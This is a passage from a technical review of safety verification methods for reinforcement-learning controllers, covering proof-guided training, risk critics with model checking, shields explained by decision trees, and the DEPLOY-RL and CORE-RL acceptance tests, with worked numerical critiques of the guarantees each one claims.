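König and colleagues also used failed proofs to improve trees trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. They traced each failure back to earlier states and started half of the new training episodes there. On a continuous version of Mountain Car, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree proven to reach the goal within 200 steps from every allowed start, compared with 46 of 60 when all episodes began from ordinary starting states. Cart-pole was harder. The average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423, and the verifier ran out of memory in most runs.

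Another option is to train a network that a program can verify directly, without a distilled copy. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use networks that convert exactly into logic circuits and choose one fixed action in each cell of the state space. Their check includes the time between control steps. If it fails, they search backwards for a cell where a different action would avoid the danger and change the circuit only in that cell. They repaired unsafe controllers on three tasks this way, and each proof applies to the controller that actually runs.

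## Simulated robots and industrial plants: drawing the trusted region from measured risk

A proof requires a model of the system, but many robots and plants have no model that is both accurate and small enough to check. Engineers can instead record the outcomes of a policy's actions and estimate how likely each action is to lead to harm. Fogla and colleagues' car handed over control whenever its trees disagreed, whether or not the disagreement was likely to cause harm. If the handover depends on the estimated risk of harm instead, the trusted region is the set of states or operating conditions where that risk is low.

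### A readable model with a risk estimate

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines a readable summary of a policy with a model checker, a search for failures and a fallback controller. The paper tests this method on neural policies for three simulated tasks. In Navigation2 and Maze, a robot must reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. In the third task, a controller chooses one of 21 insulin doses every ten minutes to keep a patient's blood glucose within a safe range.

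The summary comes from *CAPS*, an earlier method by McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022). It takes fewer than 500 recorded steps, scatters artificial points evenly among them, and trains a decision tree to tell the real states from the artificial ones. The tree's splits outline the regions the policy visits, and each region becomes a node in a graph. Arrows between nodes show the policy's actions and how often each transition occurred. Users supply descriptions such as "moving right quickly", which the method combines into a label for each node.

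People could read these graphs. When McCalmon and colleagues showed participants a frame from MountainCar, 70% of those with a CAPS graph identified both the matching node and the next action, compared with 16% for the best rival graph. (The paper's headline figures, 80% and 10%, cover only the 20 participants in each group who took longest.)

Le and colleagues add a risk estimate to each node. It comes from a network called a risk critic, which learns the expected cost of safety violations if the policy takes action a now and carries on as usual:

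Q_risk(s, a) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

Here cₜ is the safety cost t steps from now, for example 1 for a collision. The discount factor γ gives later harm less weight, so this value is not a probability of harm. With γ = 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in 20 steps counts as only 0.12. A fallback triggered at 0.5 would take control only six steps before the collision, which may be too late to stop a heavy vehicle.

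Nodes with a high risk estimate count as unsafe. Storm, a model checker like PRISM, then checks whether the policy's probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe node meets a required minimum. If not, it returns a path that leads to an unsafe node.

Such a path doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, though Le and colleagues treat it as certain proof. Suppose some recorded runs went from node A to node B, and others went from B to an unsafe node C. The runs from A may always enter B on the left, while only states on the right of B lead to C. The graph then contains the path A–B–C even though the policy never follows it.

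The graph can also hide dangerous states. In *xSRL*, an earlier version of the method by Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024), a node's risk is the average risk of its states. If 95 states have a risk of 0.02 and five have a risk of 0.98, the average is 0.068 and the node looks safe.

### Searching where the records are thin

If Storm finds no violation, the method searches for failures that the graph missed:

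1. Rank the recorded states by estimated risk and start from the riskiest.
2. Run the policy and use five networks to judge how familiar each state and action are. Large differences between the networks' outputs indicate that the recordings contain few similar cases.
3. If the state is familiar, shift it slightly in the direction that makes the policy's value estimates less consistent with each other. Repeat until it is unfamiliar or the number of shifts reaches a limit.
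4. If the risk critic's estimate is above a threshold, record a violation and stop. Otherwise take the action and continue.

Each search had a budget of 100 runs. Le and colleagues ran it even where Storm had already found violations, so that they could compare the two:

| | Maze | Navigation2 | Insulin dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph nodes that preserve the policy's action | 51% | 83% | 37% |
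| Violations found by the search | 94 | 86 | under 100 |
| Violations found by the search, with fallback | 63 | 57 | not tested |
| Violations found by Storm, with fallback | 0 | 0 | not tested |

Without the fallback, Storm found only 5 to 11 violations per task. DRLFuzz, an older search method, found 100 in insulin dosing, but these were much closer to the recorded data. The new search's violations were more varied than DRLFuzz's in insulin dosing and less varied in the two navigation tasks.

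The search deliberately starts from the riskiest states, so these counts are not failure rates. As the algorithm is written, step 4 records a violation when the critic predicts enough harm, not when an accident is observed, so an overcautious critic would produce many violations without collisions. Some of the shifted states may also be impossible. In insulin dosing, allowing up to 20 shifts gave violations about ten times as far from the recorded data as the standard setting did. Le and colleagues count this distance as novelty, but it could also mean that the violations involve combinations of glucose and insulin that no patient would have.

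### A guarantee that assumes most of its conclusion

Le and colleagues state their guarantee in the "probably approximately correct" form that is common in learning theory:

P( the policy has an unsafe run that the method misses ) ≤ δ

It rests on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a node already marked as risky.
- The risk critic's error is at most ε_r for every state and action.
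- The five networks recognise unfamiliar states and actions, except with probability δ.

The δ in the conclusion is the δ in the third assumption, and the paper doesn't measure it. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of search runs, so it would be the same after one run as after a million. Recognising that a region is unfamiliar also doesn't ensure that the search finds every unsafe run in it.

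The first assumption is doubtful for a graph built from a limited set of recordings, and Storm missed most of the violations that the search found. The second is also doubtful. In one published graph for Navigation2, the starting node has a risk estimate of −0.5. Safety costs are never negative, so this estimate is too low by at least 0.5 unless the drawing uses a different scale.

Shefin and colleagues measured how well such graphs matched five versions of a Navigation2 controller. The graphs predicted between 32% and 63% of actions correctly, and their risk values differed from the critic's by 33% to 63% on a normalised scale. In the paper's introduction, they state an error below 33.5%, but only one of the five graphs achieved this. The risk figures compare the graph with the critic, so they exclude any error in the critic itself.

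### Switching to the fallback

When the policy is running, the method checks each action before carrying it out:

if Q_risk(s, a) > threshold, use the fallback controller's action instead

The fallback is a second policy, trained to behave as differently as possible from an adversary that seeks out danger. This trains for safety only indirectly, because a policy can behave very differently from the adversary and still be unsafe.

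With the fallback switched on, the search found about a third fewer violations in both navigation tasks. This is weak evidence of safety because the same critic triggers the fallback and counts the violations. The drop shows that the critic classifies the fallback's actions as safe more often than the policy's, but it doesn't show how many collisions the fallback prevented. Storm's result is also a reason for caution, because the graph passed Storm's check completely while the search still found 63 and 57 violations.

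Shefin and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured how long the robot stayed safe. They forced a Navigation2 controller to take harmful actions in states with high estimated risk. At an attack rate of 50%, its safety score fell by about 72%. The attack had far less effect on a controller with the same kind of fallback.

Le and colleagues did not test the fallback on insulin dosing. Low blood sugar develops long after the doses that cause it, so by the time the estimated risk is high, it may be too late for any single action to prevent it.

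### Shields and four kinds of state

A shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions before they reach the system. Le and colleagues' switch is a simple shield based on a learned estimate. A classical shield calculates the risk from a model of the environment that lists every state, every action and the probability of every outcome. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built classical shields and explained them with decision trees.

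The calculation starts with the risk of a state, which is the lowest probability of a safety violation within h steps that any policy could achieve from there. The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

Suppose a robot on ice moves north. With probability 0.95 it reaches a cell with a risk of 0.02, and with probability 0.05 it slips into a hole. The action's risk is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.069. If the threshold ε is 0.075, the shield allows the move. If the cell to the north had a risk of 0.04, the total would be 0.088 and the shield would block the move.

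Applying this to every action sorts the states into four categories:

| State | Actions with risk at most ε | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | all | every action |
| Critical | some | only those actions |
| Dangerous | none, though no violation has occurred yet | the least risky action |
| Unsafe | a violation has already occurred | nothing |

The cart-pole state with the pole at 11.9° and falling fast would count as dangerous, even though a surrogate tree's confidence in its action there can be close to 100%.

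The threshold applies to one action at a time and assumes that the controller behaves as safely as possible afterwards, so it does not limit the risk of a whole episode. If an action has a 5% chance of disaster and otherwise leads back to safety, a shield with ε = 0.075 allows it every time. A controller that takes it 20 times has a 64% chance of disaster. Setting ε to zero blocks that action wherever a risk-free one exists. Where randomness makes some risk unavoidable, the state counts as dangerous and the shield allows the least risky action.

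### Trees that explain the risk calculation

A shield is normally a large lookup table, which is as hard to read as a neural network. Rieder and colleagues replace it with three levels of explanation. The Level 1 tree sorts states into the four categories. For each leaf with critical or dangerous states, a Level 2 tree shows which actions the shield allows. If the user asks why an action is blocked, a Level 3 tree lists likely sequences of events that follow the action, adding sequences until their combined probability exceeds the threshold.

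In one example, a car is between 3 and 10 metres from an obstacle. The Level 1 tree classifies the state as critical. The Level 2 tree identifies braking as the only safe action below 5 metres. The Level 3 tree shows that if the car keeps its speed for one more step, it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes afterwards.

These trees learn labels from the risk calculation instead of imitating a teacher policy. They train on every state in the model until they classify all of them correctly, so a confidence of 1.00 means that every modelled state in the leaf has the same category. In a surrogate tree, a pure leaf may have that confidence only because of a lucky sample. The neural controller still chooses among the permitted actions, and the trees don't explain its choice.

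The table gives the number of entries in each shield and the number of nodes in the trees:

| Task | Lookup table | One tree for the whole shield | Level 1 tree | Average Level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two-lane road, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three-lane road, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three-lane road, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
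| Aircraft taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Aircraft taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree rather than from splitting the explanation into levels, which helps mainly in the two variable-speed tasks. Some trees are much larger than average, such as one Level 2 tree for the two-lane road with variable speed, which has 81 nodes. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability only by size and leave a user study to future work.

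### What the shield needs to know

The trees stay small partly because people provide useful quantities to test, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated, much as pole urgency helped the pendulum tree. Rieder and colleagues note that one more such quantity would drastically shrink the trees for the hardest road task, but that defining it takes detailed knowledge of the task. Tree size also depends on the environment. On grids of slippery ice, the trees stayed small when holes covered about 4% of the cells and grew when holes covered 20%.

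The larger requirement is a model that gives the probabilities of all outcomes that affect safety and has few enough states to enumerate. The shield also needs the safety rule, but not the reward or any details of how the controller works. Computing the shield for the largest road task took 50 seconds on a laptop. A process with dozens of continuous measurements would need a much coarser model.

If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer covers the real system. On the three-lane road with variable speed, the threshold was zero, so no crash was possible under the model, but some still occurred during training because the model didn't match the simulator exactly. Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, notes that a monitor may also fail to recognise anything outside its specification. For example, a shield that only checks the distance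 to other cars will not react to a child on the road.

### DEPLOY-RL: approving or rejecting a whole policy

Large industrial plants rarely have a model that a program can enumerate, but many have a simulator. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) use a simulator to decide whether a finished policy should run at all. They tested the method on a digital twin of a paper machine (a simulator fitted to a particular real machine) and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The method does not use a surrogate of the policy.

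A test scenario x specifies conditions such as sensor noise, delays in the controls and gradual drift. Each run receives a safety score:

score(x) = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time)

Tail risk measures how bad the worst cases are, and recovery time is a fraction of the run. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a violation rate of 30% lowers the score by only 0.15, and such a run still passes if the other two terms together lower it by no more than 0.05.

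Running every combination of conditions would take too long, so Jang and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to the scores, which gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for untested conditions. The next test is the scenario with the highest value of

−|μ(x) − 0.8| + βσ(x) + γw(x)

The first term is larger for scenarios near the boundary between success and failure, the second is larger for uncertain ones, and w(x) gives more weight to conditions that the plant is likely to meet. With β = 2 and without the paper's rescaling, a scenario with a predicted score of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.02 has a value of −0.15 + 0.04 = −0.11. An equally likely scenario with a predicted score of 0.81 and an uncertainty of 0.05 has a value of −0.01 + 0.10 = 0.09, so the method tests the second.

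The result is a map of the conditions under which the policy is likely to be safe. A neural network called the certifier then predicts the policy's risk, p̂, from a summary of the map. The guarantee applies only to the decision based on p̂, so an operator who wants to know whether the policy can handle a particular delay has only the Gaussian process's estimate, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

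### Conformal calibration

The certifier may underestimate the risk, so Jang and colleagues add a safety margin based on its past mistakes. The procedure resembles the prediction intervals for continuous actions, with whole policies in place of states. They take about 500 other policies and test each in fresh scenarios drawn from a "deployment contract", a distribution of conditions that is 70% normal and 30% stressful. A policy counts as unsafe (y = 1) if it fails in more than 5% of these scenarios, and as safe (y = 0) otherwise. Its calibration score is

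s = max(0, y − p̂)

This score is zero for every safe policy and large for an unsafe policy whose predicted risk was low. With 500 policies and an error level of 10%, the margin q is the 451st smallest score. If a new policy comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is above q is at most 50/501, or just under 10%.

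The decision follows from p̂ and q:

- approve the policy if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05
- reject it if p̂ > 0.05
- otherwise abstain, which leaves the plant with a conventional controller

An unsafe policy with p̂ ≤ 0.05 has a score of at least 0.95. The rule approves policies only when q is at most 0.05, so it can approve an unsafe policy only if that policy's score is above q, which happens less than 10% of the time.

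The rule can be very sensitive to a few calibration policies. Suppose 100 of the 500 are unsafe, and the certifier gives 60 of them a risk of 0.97 and the other 40 a risk of 0.30. The scores are then 400 zeros, 60 values of 0.03 and 40 values of 0.70. The 451st score is 0.03, so the rule approves any policy with p̂ ≤ 0.02. If the certifier had instead given 50 of the unsafe policies a risk of 0.97 and the other 50 a risk of 0.30, the 451st score would be 0.70 and the rule could not approve any policy. This would happen even though the rule would reject all 50 policies with a risk of 0.30 anyway, since 0.30 is far above 0.05.

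### What the 10% bound allows

Jang and colleagues prove that

P( policy is approved and unsafe ) ≤ 0.10

This covers all policies that go through the procedure, including those it rejects. An operator would rather know how many approved policies are unsafe, and for that the bound has to be divided by the approval rate:

P( unsafe | approved ) ≤ 0.10 / P( approved )

If the procedure approves 40% of policies, up to 0.10/0.40 = 25% of the approved policies could be unsafe. If it approves only 10%, all of them could be unsafe without violating the bound. If fewer than 10% of all policies are unsafe, approving every policy without testing would also satisfy the bound.

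The measured results were much better than the bound. On average over the two plants, 4.4% of approved policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best other method in the main comparison, which used an ensemble of networks. DEPLOY-RL's coverage, the share of policies it either approved or rejected, was 88.6%. The paper doesn't give the share it approved, so readers can't work out what the bound implies for approved policies.

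The comparison with 8.6% also somewhat overstates DEPLOY-RL's advantage. A closer rival, which searches for the boundary without considering which conditions are likely, appears only in a second table. With every method adjusted to 85% coverage, 7.2% of that rival's approvals were unsafe, compared with 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL. DEPLOY-RL's rate was 3.7% on the paper machine and 5.1% on the chemical plant, the public benchmark, where it missed the paper's 5% target.

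The guarantee again depends on exchangeability, so the new policy must be like a random draw from the same source as the calibration policies. Jang and colleagues produced their calibration policies by training 18 configurations with about 28 random seeds each. In practice, an engineer would probably train many policies and submit the one with the highest simulated reward. That policy is not a random draw, and it may have scored well by exploiting errors in the simulator. Jang and colleagues list selection bias among the problems that would invalidate the guarantee.

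The stress distribution must also be accurate. When actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the share of unsafe approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2%, and at 30% it reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. Even with a correct contract, a policy that never fails in normal conditions but fails in 15% of stressful ones counts as safe because its overall failure rate is 4.5%, although the operator would see a 15% failure rate during a stressful month.

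### CORE-RL: testing the policy directly

An acceptance test can avoid the assumption about other policies by running only the policy in question. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for controllers whose vendors keep the code secret. An episode fails if the controller misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget. The test uses the number of failures to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true failure rate that holds with 90% confidence. The policy passes if this limit is at most 5%.

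They ran 12 policies for 10,000 episodes each, and only two passed. One policy for a simulated four-legged robot failed its task in 1.6% of episodes but exceeded its safety budget in 80%. A policy for a car failed in 4.6% of episodes and was narrowly rejected because its upper limit was 5.1%.

A smaller test is sometimes enough. GS and colleagues calculate that a policy can pass with no failures in 45 episodes or three in 132. DEPLOY-RL's search uses about 152 runs per policy. If those runs were instead drawn at random from the contract, a policy with at most three failures would pass the direct test. An unsafe policy would have at most a 10% chance of passing, however the engineer had chosen it, provided the test scenarios were new. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 93% of the time, but one with a rate of 4% would pass only about 14%.

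The direct test also needs no calibration policies. Jang and colleagues recommend running at least 500 scenarios to label each of their calibration policies, or about 250,000 runs before the first decision. DEPLOY-RL might still be worthwhile for a company that assesses a great many similar policies or wants the map of failure conditions.

CORE-RL can also produce a simple map by repeating the test at different noise levels and tightening each limit so that all of them hold at the same time. A policy that steers a robot to a goal failed in 2.9% of episodes without noise, 3.0% with random movement errors of 10% of the movement range, and 38.9% with sensor errors of only 5%. Its trusted region therefore includes the 10% movement errors but not the 5% sensor errors.
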